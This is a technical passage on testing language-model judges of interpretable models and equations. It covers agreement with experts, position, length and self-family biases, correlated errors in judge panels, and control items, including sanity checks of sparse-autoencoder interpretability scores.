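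Anyone building a language model judge should test each axis of its rubric separately, because a pass on the total could hide a failure on plausibility. Calderon and colleagues cite a study of dietetics and mental health by Szymanski and colleagues as evidence that language models may struggle with tasks that need specialist knowledge.

Adding examples to the prompt sometimes helped a lot. With four summaries and their human ratings in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's average winning rate on the summaries rose from 0 to 0.77, while its correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Calderon and colleagues attribute improvements like this to the examples bringing the spread of the models' scores closer to that of the human ones. A few expert-rated examples may be the easiest way to correct a judge that ranks candidates reasonably well but uses the wrong part of the scale.

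Omar and colleagues tested 18 more recent models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35 per cent. When each judge used its best of up to five prompting techniques, the pass rate rose to 47 per cent. The higher figure probably overstates how well the judges do, because the prompts were chosen using the test data. A builder who tries several prompts should set aside some rated candidates for the final check.

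The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed the test on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed it on 8 of 17. No judge passed the test on a dataset about persuasion, although judging what persuades people is perhaps closely related to judging plausibility. Three human ratings for that dataset had an alpha of 0.31. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating lowered alpha to 0.06, and the best replacement gave only 0.18.

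The studies closest to choosing interpretable models have mostly used lay people. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, recruited 206 people online and kept the answers of 196. The participants rated 30 explanations of what a person would have to change to get a different decision from a model, using eight criteria that included feasibility, completeness and trust. The researchers averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high, so a judge that guessed at random would be right a third of the time.

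Without further training, GPT-4 was right up to 63 per cent of the time. Llama 3 70B reached 85 per cent after fine-tuning on some of the human ratings. But it had already trained on other ratings of the explanations in that test, and scores on most of the criteria are positively correlated. On six explanations it had never seen, its accuracy was 81 per cent.

Accuracy varied a lot between the criteria. It was 100 per cent for understandability, but this criterion was easy to judge because Domnich and colleagues had written all the explanations to be clear. Average ratings ran only from 3.92 to 5.58 out of 6, so "low" was never the right answer. Trust meant believing that the suggested change would bring about the desired outcome, so it is the criterion closest to plausibility. Accuracy on trust was only 50 per cent for unseen explanations, both before and after fine-tuning. This figure is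 very uncertain because the test had only six explanations, but it does not support the idea that a few hundred ratings can teach a judge what people find believable.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network that told two species of iris apart by the size of their petals and sepals. The 38 participants, mostly researchers and students, saw either a list of how much each measurement had counted (from a method called LIME), some similar flowers from the training data, or no explanation. They guessed the network's answer and rated the explanation on five statements about, for example, how understandable or complete it was. GPT-4o and a small Mistral model did the same, giving 38 responses each.

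People and language models both gave their lowest ratings, by a clear margin, when there was no explanation. People didn't reliably distinguish between the two real explanations on any of the five statements, whereas GPT-4o did on all five. Understandability was the only quality on which the three kinds of judge showed no significant difference, and only for the two real explanations. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace human judges.

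In the detailed comparisons, GPT-4o's ratings for LIME didn't differ significantly from people's on any of the five statements, and the mismatch came from Mistral. For the similar flowers, the mismatch came from GPT-4o instead. A non-significant difference doesn't establish agreement, especially with only 38 people. The tests also compared average ratings, so they couldn't show whether the judges and the people favoured the same individual explanations. GPT-4o's ratings varied so little from one response to the next that tiny differences became highly significant.

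GPT-4o also guessed the network's answers about equally well with and without an explanation, although it rated the condition with no explanation far lower. The prompt included the average measurements of each species, which may have been enough for it to guess the answers. Its ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether the explanations helped it.

### When experts disagree

Experts may disagree for reasons that the builder can fix. The instructions may be vague, some raters may not know the subject, or the raters may have different uses in mind. Chen and Cummings did not tell people where the data came from or what the model was for, and ten of the 33 said they wanted to know. Some people chose the model with only two hidden states because they preferred simple models, while another wrote that explaining everything with just two variables "sounds dangerous". Stating the model's purpose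 might have resolved some of this disagreement.

If the experts barely agree even after this, a judge has little to match. It will probably fail Calderon and colleagues' replacement test, because disagreement among the experts adds noise. Omar and colleagues' replacement test instead makes an allowance that grows with the experts' disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass this test once the experts' alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using it only if the experts' alpha is at least 0.2.

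Experts can also disagree for good reasons, and averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. Suppose ten specialists score two equations from 1 to 5. All ten give the first equation a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both equations average 3, but the specialists agree that the first is mediocre and are split on the second. A judge that gives the second equation a 3 matches the average exactly, even though no specialist gave it that score.

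Calderon and colleagues' test would nevertheless favour that judge. They prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority verdict, or the mean score where raters use a scale. This ideal is reasonable if the experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing, but not if they belong to different schools of thought.

One remedy is to keep the whole distribution of ratings. The judge can estimate how many out of ten specialists would accept a candidate, and the builder can measure how far these estimates are from the real counts. Agreement then means predicting the split correctly, which distinguishes a candidate that half the specialists reject from one that they all find passable.

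The distribution also shows how well a judge that gives single verdicts could do. Suppose nine out of ten specialists agree on half of the candidates, and they split six to four on the other half. No judge could match a randomly chosen specialist more than 75 per cent of the time, so 72 per cent may look low but would be close to the best possible score.

Another remedy is to model groups of users or single users. Domnich and colleagues picked one person from each of the four largest clusters of similar raters and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 70B on each person's ratings. Accuracy on the remaining ratings was about 90 per cent for two of them, 87 per cent for the third and 66 per cent for the fourth, who may have been less consistent. These figures are probably too high, because the test again included explanations that had appeared in training under other criteria. The whole questionnaire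 took only 42 minutes on average, although specialists would need longer for difficult equations.

When raters belong to different groups, Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group, which takes at least three ratings per candidate from every group. In their simulations with a larger and a smaller group that held different views, a judge that followed the larger group and ignored the smaller one usually passed a single pooled test. They also offer a stricter version, which a judge fails if it makes the panel much *more* consistent than the people were, because such a judge hides the differences among people.

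A builder who tests a judge against separate groups of experts should report its agreement with each group. If a judge of medical risk formulas has a kappa of 0.6 with statisticians and 0.2 with nurses, an average of 0.4 understates its agreement with the statisticians and overstates its agreement with the nurses. The judge might be useful for the statisticians, but the nurses would need a judge with its own prompt and test, and the two judges could reasonably choose different formulas.

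## Checking the judge for biases

A judge can agree well with the experts on average and still change its verdict when two candidates are swapped or a paragraph of explanation is added. A bias here is a change in score caused by something irrelevant to the criterion, so what counts as a bias depends on the criterion. Expanding the brackets in an equation should not affect its domain plausibility, because the predictions stay the same, but it can legitimately affect interpretability, since some readers will find one form easier.

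Each test changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and compares the results. Scores vary a little between identical runs, so only a difference larger than this variation is evidence of bias.

| Possible bias | What to change | What researchers have measured it on |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which candidate comes first | Chatbot answers, summaries, advertising |
| Explanation | Length or polish of the accompanying text | Chatbot answers, code, questions about images |
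| Own family | The named author, then the judge | Chatbot and medical answers |
| Familiar form | The algebraic form of the equation | Recognising theorems and writing equations, but not judging them |
| Short formulas | The number of symbols, with the same predictions | Applying simple logical rules, but not judging them |
| Rubric wording | Phrasing and order of the criteria | Scoring text |

So for most of these biases, the effect on a judge of equations is an inference from other material.

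### Order of presentation

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers and showed each pair in both orders. They measured position bias as the gap between 50 per cent and the share of verdicts that went to the first answer. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. (They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those judges might behave differently in ordinary use.)

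A judge with little bias on one task may have much more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in that test, but when *BayesJudge* (2026) used it to compare summaries, the order affected its verdict on 908 pairs. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of those pairs and the first both times in one.

Why a given judge favours one position is unclear, but a simple model shows when it matters. *OSCAR* (2026) adds a position effect to a standard model of pairwise comparisons. Leaving out its other terms, the log-odds that the first candidate wins are

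$$\gamma\,(q_1 - q_2) + \beta$$

where q₁ and q₂ are the candidates' qualities, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality and β its preference for the first position. If one candidate is much better, β hardly matters. If the two are nearly equal, β decides. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts therefore often matter least for recovering a whole ranking. That is less comforting for someone who has to pick one winner from several candidates that fit equally well.

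Repeating the same prompt won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges and also the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992, because it kept favouring the same position.

Suppose that two search programs, A and B, each propose an equation for 200 datasets, and a judge compares each pair in both orders. The same equation wins both times in 150 pairs, the first-shown equation wins both times in 38, and the second-shown wins both times in 12. A quarter of the verdicts therefore depend on order. This rate is realistic for subjective criteria. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers containing advertising, and an average of 31.4 per cent of verdicts failed the swap test. The best judge failed on 24.4 per cent.

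The 50 unstable verdicts split 38 to 12 in favour of the first position. If they were pure noise, a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times, so this judge favours the first position. Yet the first-shown equation wins only 226 of the 400 comparisons, or 56.5 per cent, which gives a position bias of 6.5 points. That figure alone does not show how many verdicts depend on order.

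Now suppose that A's equations win 80 of the 150 stable pairs and B's win 70. The totals depend on how the builder runs the comparison:

| Procedure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, A always first | 118 | 82 |
| One pass, B always first | 92 | 108 |
| Both orders, with unstable verdicts as ties worth half a point each | 105 | 95 |

A appears to win clearly in the first row, with a result that would pass an ordinary significance test (p ≈ 0.01), but B leads in the second. With ties, A leads 80 to 70 in the stable pairs, a gap that chance could easily produce. The results show no reliable difference, so the builder should choose based on fit or ask a specialist. Showing each pair once in random order would remove the advantage of going first, but chance alone could still put A's total between about 98 and 112.

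The same scoring works for a shortlist, where each candidate gets half a point for every tie. It is less useful if the judge reverses too many verdicts. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), four older open-weight judges reversed 55.4 per cent of their verdicts after a swap, which is more than random noise alone could produce. Turning these reversals into ties removes the position effect, but it also discards any real preference on more than half the pairs.

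Scoring candidates separately avoids bias from the order of the candidates, but the order of the rubric's items can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order of these items with a balanced one. Switching between the two changed which answer ranked first in 21 to 38 per cent of cases, even for the judge with the lowest measured bias.

### The accompanying explanation

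When a language model proposes candidates, it often includes a few sentences on why they make sense. A judge may mistake a long explanation for a rigorous one. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests this mechanism for code.

Studies of length bias disagree, probably because their designs differ. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict and found almost no relationship, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) instead expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, so that a fair judge should declare a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, although its correlation in the first study was 0.0025. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

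The padded pairs are a better test of length bias than ordinary answers, which also differ in quality, because the effects of length and quality can mask each other. In the padded pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, so the direction of the bias depends on the judge.

Formatting mattered more than length. Soumik's five judges favoured markdown (headings, lists and bold type) over plain prose with the same content by 0.10 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Judges may similarly favour a typeset equation over the same equation written as a line of code.

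Of the material here, code is the closest to equations, because it can be rewritten without changing what it does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested such rewrites in five programming languages. Longer variable names, claims of authority and comments asserting that the code was correct typically raised its scores. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and the mitigations tested didn't solve the problem.

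An explanation can also make a judge more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), plausible explanations made 12 of 14 judges more likely to accept candidate answers, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Mismatched explanations made the judges stricter, so the effect depended on an explanation's content as well as its presence.

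A judge used for model selection may favor the proposer that writes the best explanations. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) had three judges rate formulas for readability and domain plausibility, and showed each formula with a plain-English explanation, so the scores could reflect the formula or the explanation. A builder can separate the two effects by having the judge score each formula alone, then with its explanation, then with a padded explanation that adds no information. If padding changes the score, the simplest remedy is to remove the explanations and have one program print every candidate in the same format. If the judge needs a mechanism to assess, the builder can limit each mechanism's description to one sentence of fixed length.

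### The judge's own family

A judge may favour text from models in its own family, such as one Qwen model judging another's work. This is hard to measure because the family's work may really be better. Awuni and colleagues solve this by keeping the author fixed and changing the judge. If P(j, c) is the average support that judges from family j give to answers from family c, the same-family advantage of f is

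$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

where m is the number of families. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 0.497 of the available support. On its own, this looks like a fair judge, or even a harsh one. But the other three gave those answers an average of only 0.421, so Yi had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points. The four families' advantages ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points over 9,312 judgments. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the pairs didn't shrink the effect.

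Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges assigned about twice the average probability per token (roughly, per word fragment) to text from their own family, and adding this probability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. Awuni and colleagues call this finding a description and don't claim to have shown a cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a judge can also mark a wrong answer as correct because it would have made the same mistake. For candidate models, this could be more harmful than a bias toward familiar prose. If a language model proposes an equation based on a false assumption about the physics, a judge from the same family may approve it for the same reason. Lee and colleagues used the same language model as both proposer and judge in their kernel experiments.

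The bias also appears in newer models, to varying degrees. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly more lenient towards their own families, after adjusting for each judge's strictness. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some weaker Claude models had almost no preference for their own work and that Llama 3 8B marked its own down. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer just because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers one from an equally capable model.

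Hiding the author's name is easy but removes little of a judge's bias towards its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. The rest presumably comes from the answers themselves. A bare equation from PySR has no prose style for the judge to favour, so the bias should matter most when a language model writes the candidates or their explanations.

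The builder can measure the effect of author labels by showing the judge the same candidates with the true author, a false author and no author. Judges from other model families should also score the candidates, so that the builder can calculate the advantage described above. The test should include an equation written by a person if one is available. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), judges heavily favoured research questions written by language models over those from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from real papers.

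### Familiar forms and short formulas

A preference for known physics can be justified. A cosmologist has good reason to favour the Friedmann equation, and the same reason could apply to a judge. The preference becomes a bias when the score depends on recognising how an equation is written, because a correct new law then scores lower than a textbook equation, or even than a wrong equation that resembles one.

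The evidence that language models depend on familiar forms comes from other tasks. *TREAT* (2026) rewrote theorems in mathematically equivalent forms and found that models' ability to recognise them varied with the theorem and the type of rewriting.

*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different roles for a language model in equation discovery. When the model wrote the equations itself, it was almost perfect on standard scientific forms but failed badly on unusual ones for bacterial growth and for stress and strain. In another condition, PySR wrote the equations and the language model chose which to keep, based on both their numerical results and their plausibility. On 74 equations from the Feynman physics lectures, this method did slightly worse than fixed numerical thresholds, and its results varied much more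 between runs.

That second result is a rare measurement of a judge on equations, but it doesn't isolate a preference for familiar forms. The correct answers were mostly famous equations, so such a preference would have helped the judge choose correctly. The judge also did poorly on one standard physical equation, that of an oscillator. Xie and colleagues say this happened because the judge has difficulty telling similar equations apart when their errors differ only slightly.

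The direct test is to rewrite a candidate so that it looks different but predicts the same values. The logarithmic law from the microscopy experiment can take these forms, among others:

- r = V(0.000786 ln t + 0.00781)
- r = 0.000786 V ln(t / 0.000048)
- r = V ln(1.00784 t^0.000786)

Apart from rounding, they are the same law. The second looks like a standard creep law with a characteristic time, while the third doesn't look like any textbook law. If the judge gives the second an 8 and the third a 4 for plausibility, it is scoring the notation. A difference in interpretability scores would be reasonable, since the third is harder to read. In ordinary use, the builder can avoid this problem by having a computer algebra program put every candidate into the same standard form before the judge sees it, or by averaging the plausibility score over several forms.

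Adding a question about novelty is a less promising remedy. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared ratings from three language-model judges with 25,139 expert ratings. The judges' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and the judges were especially poor at assessing novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) also found that judgments of novelty were highly unstable.

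A judge might also favour short formulas, which would count complexity twice and could remove a term that the mechanism needs. The evidence for this bias is weaker still. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, one that copied the first bit of the input and one that took the majority of three other bits. GPT-4 used the simpler rule to make its predictions. But using a simple rule is different from rating it as more plausible, and people don't consistently rate shorter rules as more plausible. The microscopy scores can't settle the question either, because Gemini was following a rubric that penalised complexity.

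Rewriting a law in an equivalent form can also test for length bias. V(a ln t + b) and aV ln t + bV are the same law, but the second has more symbols. A judge that repeatedly gives the expanded version a lower plausibility score is probably responding to length. The test should cover several laws, including some whose longer form is more familiar, because otherwise it can't distinguish a preference for shorter forms from a preference for familiar ones.

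### Wording of the rubric

A language model's answer depends on all the text in its prompt, so replacing a word with a synonym can change a score that was close to the boundary between two levels. This matters most when the leading candidates are nearly tied, because the builder's choice of words may then determine which one wins.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a judge's reliability with three small changes to its prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks, and synonyms for verbs and adjectives. It treats a complete rewording as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check. This distinction is useful because a judge is unreliable if a typing error changes its choice of winner, but a full paraphrase may change the winner by asking for something slightly different. In that case, only the experts' ratings can show which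 version is better.

A builder could prepare three versions with small changes and two full paraphrases, score the shortlist with each, and record how often the top candidate changes. One version should also reverse the order of the criteria. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* found smaller differences between scoring methods under these changes when the rubric was simple and concise, which is another reason to prefer a few clear questions to a page of rules. *JudgeSense* recommends using a fixed set of paraphrases so that results are comparable across judges.

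### Combining remedies, and the limits of panels

Soumik compared several remedies on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human preferences. The best combined a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders, with disagreements counted as ties. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using both orders alone raised Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, but this gain was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Even the combined method produced smaller gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were not significant. So the builder should test a remedy on the chosen judge before paying for twice as many calls.

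Another common remedy is a panel of judges from different providers, which can cancel preferences that differ between members. If one judge favours the answer shown first and another the answer shown second, or each favours models from its own family, the average will be fairer than either judge alone. The choice of members still matters, because in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

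A panel can't cancel an error that its members share. The usual way to measure this is to find how strongly the judges' errors correlate, then calculate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

where n is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with uncorrelated errors count as nine, and nine that always make the same errors count as one.

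*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On a second dataset, the best judge was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel. More complicated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

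More capable judges may share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised this effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time and those three 68.0 per cent.

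Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports correlated errors between language models and a separate class of models built to make decisions. Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for judgments of equations, but the judges may well share the error of preferring textbook forms, because they all learned from much the same textbooks.

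The builder should also avoid treating every vote as separate evidence. Ten judges comparing 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but cover only 100 pairs. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, counting the votes separately gave a significant result in 79 per cent of samples, compared with 52 per cent when counting each pair once. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the panel's shared mistakes. The builder can use the candidates that experts have already rated, and if two judges make nearly all the same errors on them, can drop one to save the cost of running it.

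## Checking that wrong models score badly

Candidates that are both fluent and false may be rare in an ordinary sample, so a judge can match the experts there and still approve them. Builders therefore need control items, which are candidate models made wrong on purpose that a sound judge should score low. Four kinds appear in the literature:

| Control | How to make it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
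| Permuted names | Shuffle the variable names before the system writes its formula and explanation | Plausibility falls; readability need not |
| Shuffled targets | Shuffle the outcomes, so that nothing in the data predicts them | The system finds nothing, or declines to answer |
| Planted truth | Generate the data from a known formula | The system recovers that formula, and altered versions score lower |
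| Untrained network | Replace a network's learned weights with random ones | Its features score lower than those of the trained network |

The judge must be able to detect what is wrong with the model. A formula fitted to shuffled outcomes may describe a mechanism that any specialist would find reasonable, and a judge that never sees the data can't detect that the mechanism is absent from them. Shuffling the outcomes tests the whole selection system, but permuting the variable names is a better test of the judge alone.

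### A panel of judges and a set of false names

In *From Residuals to Reasons*, Rezaei and Krishnan used the first three controls. Their system starts with an ordinary predictor, such as linear regression, and shows a language model the cases with the largest errors. The language model writes a formula to correct them and explains it in English. One dataset records how much protein a cell extract makes from different mixtures of reagents. Linear regression explained 41 per cent of the variation in yield, and the language model's corrections raised this to 65 per cent. One of its proposals was that two reagents, NAD and spermidine, reinforce each other.

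To assess the corrections, the researchers took 40 of them, five from each of eight datasets, and 40 matching items from each of four other methods. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 200 items from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The judges considered whether an informed reader could restate the formula in a sentence (readability), whether the mechanism fitted textbook knowledge (plausibility), whether it had a definite form such as saturation (specificity), and whether a practitioner could design a follow-up experiment from it (actionability). The average scores were:

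| Items | Readability | Plausibility | Specificity | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's corrections | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| All pairs of variables | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| PySR | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Ten corrections written with permuted names | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | not given |

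The judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 for readability, 0.63 for plausibility, 0.68 for specificity and 0.61 for actionability. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, so plausibility and actionability fall just short. These figures cover all 200 items, including neural-network output that any judge would mark down, so agreement on the 40 corrections alone could be lower.

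The last row of the table is the control. Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the reagent names in the protein data, left the numbers alone and ran the system again. In one run it again explained its formula by synergy between NAD and spermidine, but the columns with those names held the data for folinic acid and HEPES, a substance that stabilises acidity. The judges' plausibility scores fell by 1.5 points while their readability scores hardly changed, so they were not just rewarding clear writing.

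However, the permuted corrections scored higher for plausibility than PySR's formulas, which had the right names. The comparison is rough, since the permuted corrections all come from the protein data and the PySR formulas come from eight datasets. But it suggests that a judge could easily prefer a fluent explanation with false names to an opaque formula.

Rezaei and Krishnan then made 100 permuted corrections and asked which were inconsistent with the true reagents. The individual judges flagged between 55 and 69, and two human raters flagged 80. The 31 to 45 that a judge did not flag are not necessarily misses, because shuffling the names does not always make a correction inconsistent. In the original five runs, the explanations were inconsistent in only three, and the researchers think the human raters may have flagged too many. They give no flag rate for corrections with the right names,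 which would show how often the judges raise false alarms.

Neither the judges nor the raters were domain experts, but the task may not have required expertise. The false explanation about NAD and spermidine reads exactly like the genuine one, so nobody could reject it without the true names. Rezaei and Krishnan don't explain how they presented those names. If the formula had the true names and the explanation had the false ones, anyone reading carefully could spot the mismatch. A harder test would put the true names in both. The explanation would then claim synergy between folinic acid and HEPES, and a judge would need some biochemistry to doubt it.

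The two raters also scored 230 ordinary corrections for data about incomes, school pupils and zoo animals. Their averages were 0.2 to 0.3 points below the judges', although the judges' averages came from the original 40 corrections. When asked which of two methods had the better item, the raters agreed with the judges 85 per cent of the time. These results suggest that judges can stand in for lay readers on familiar subjects, but they are little evidence of how well judges can stand in for biochemists on text about reagents.

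The other two controls mainly tested the system that writes the formulas. It found the interaction between NAD and spermidine in all five runs with real yields and in none with shuffled yields, where its corrections explained almost none of the variation. Eight of the ten corrections for shuffled yields still passed the system's quality filter, but six of those had coefficients close to zero and the other two cancelled each other out. When the instructions allowed the language model to reply that there was no structure, it did so in four of five runs on shuffled yields and in none on real ones. Builders can easily add that option to a prompt.

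The researchers planted a known truth by generating data from their own formula. Variables x₁ and x₃ had straight-line effects, and a sixth variable had no effect. The two nonlinear patterns were the interaction 2σ(3x₂x₅), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and an effect of x₄ that levelled off as x₄ moved away from zero. The researchers also planted these two patterns in a classification task. All eight corrections the system kept contained both patterns, and none used the sixth variable. One included tanh(1.5x₂x₅), which has exactly the right shape because 2σ(3u) = 1 + tanh(1.5u). However, there were only two runs per task. A judge also cannot assess domain plausibility when the variables have no meaning, so a control for that needs a known law with real variable names.

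A plausible formula may also hold only under the conditions that produced it. Rezaei and Krishnan tested formulas from one batch of protein experiments, unchanged, on other batches. The formulas improved on the base model in 95.3 per cent of tests on batches with the same reagent protocol, but in only 2.7 per cent of tests on batches with a different one. Formulas from PySR did better on the different protocol, at 13.5 per cent, despite their low plausibility scores. The judges' scores did not indicate this difference.

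### High scores for untrained networks

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use language models to score what they find, and there the controls have caused more trouble. A network represents each word fragment, or token, as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the list x as a sum of features:

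$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

Each feature j has a direction $d_j$ and an activation $z_j$, and b is a constant. The first part of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps most activations at zero, so that ideally each active feature represents one concept. Some versions replace the second part with a limit on the number of active features.

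A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. The usual scoring process is automatic:

1. Collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language-model judge with new passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a standard set of tests, uses the share of the judge's predictions that are correct as the score. These predictions have known answers, as in the simulatability tests for regression models, so it seems hard to get a high score through fluency.

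Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this process to networks that had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. In some versions they replaced the weights with noise of the same mean and variance, and in another they used the weights from before training. As a stricter control, they fed the trained model new random numbers every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

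For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 random features. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

In many settings the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the stricter control scored close to 0.5. Heap and colleagues show the averages only in plots but list scores for some individual features. Sixteen features from the largest trained model scored from 0.63 to 0.99, and four from the early layers of the stricter control scored from 0.46 to 0.57. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for the smallest Pythia models. Earlier work on one-layer networks had also found that the scores could be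 used to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

The judge may have been scoring correctly. One feature in an untrained model became active at the word "papers", and its description identified that word. Random weights still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, and a judge can easily predict when they activate. A high score correctly shows that the description matches the feature's activations, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

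Heap and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how many different tokens activate a feature. This number increased in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the randomised models. Only the trained models had features that were both activated by many different tokens and easy to describe. The researchers accept that autoencoders may find something real in trained networks, but argue that average scores don't establish it.

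### Replies and newer metrics

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoder random. GPT-4o mini described 200 features per autoencoder and judged 100 passages for each feature. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained autoencoders averaged 0.90, and a version whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points averaged 0.87.

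This does only limited damage to the metric, because the directions needed only a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points, which lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that it has learned, whereas two random directions in this network would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature activates, was also free to learn. When the researchers froze the encoder's directions, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7, so scores did fall when the features lost what the metric is supposed to measure.

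Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four autoencoders each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mostly the frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right features, just as an equation can fit data well with the wrong terms.

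Newer metrics have had mixed results against such controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using a vision model. Its own matching metrics and TAPAScore clearly separated trained from untrained autoencoders, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both controls. But the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another metric, CKNNA.

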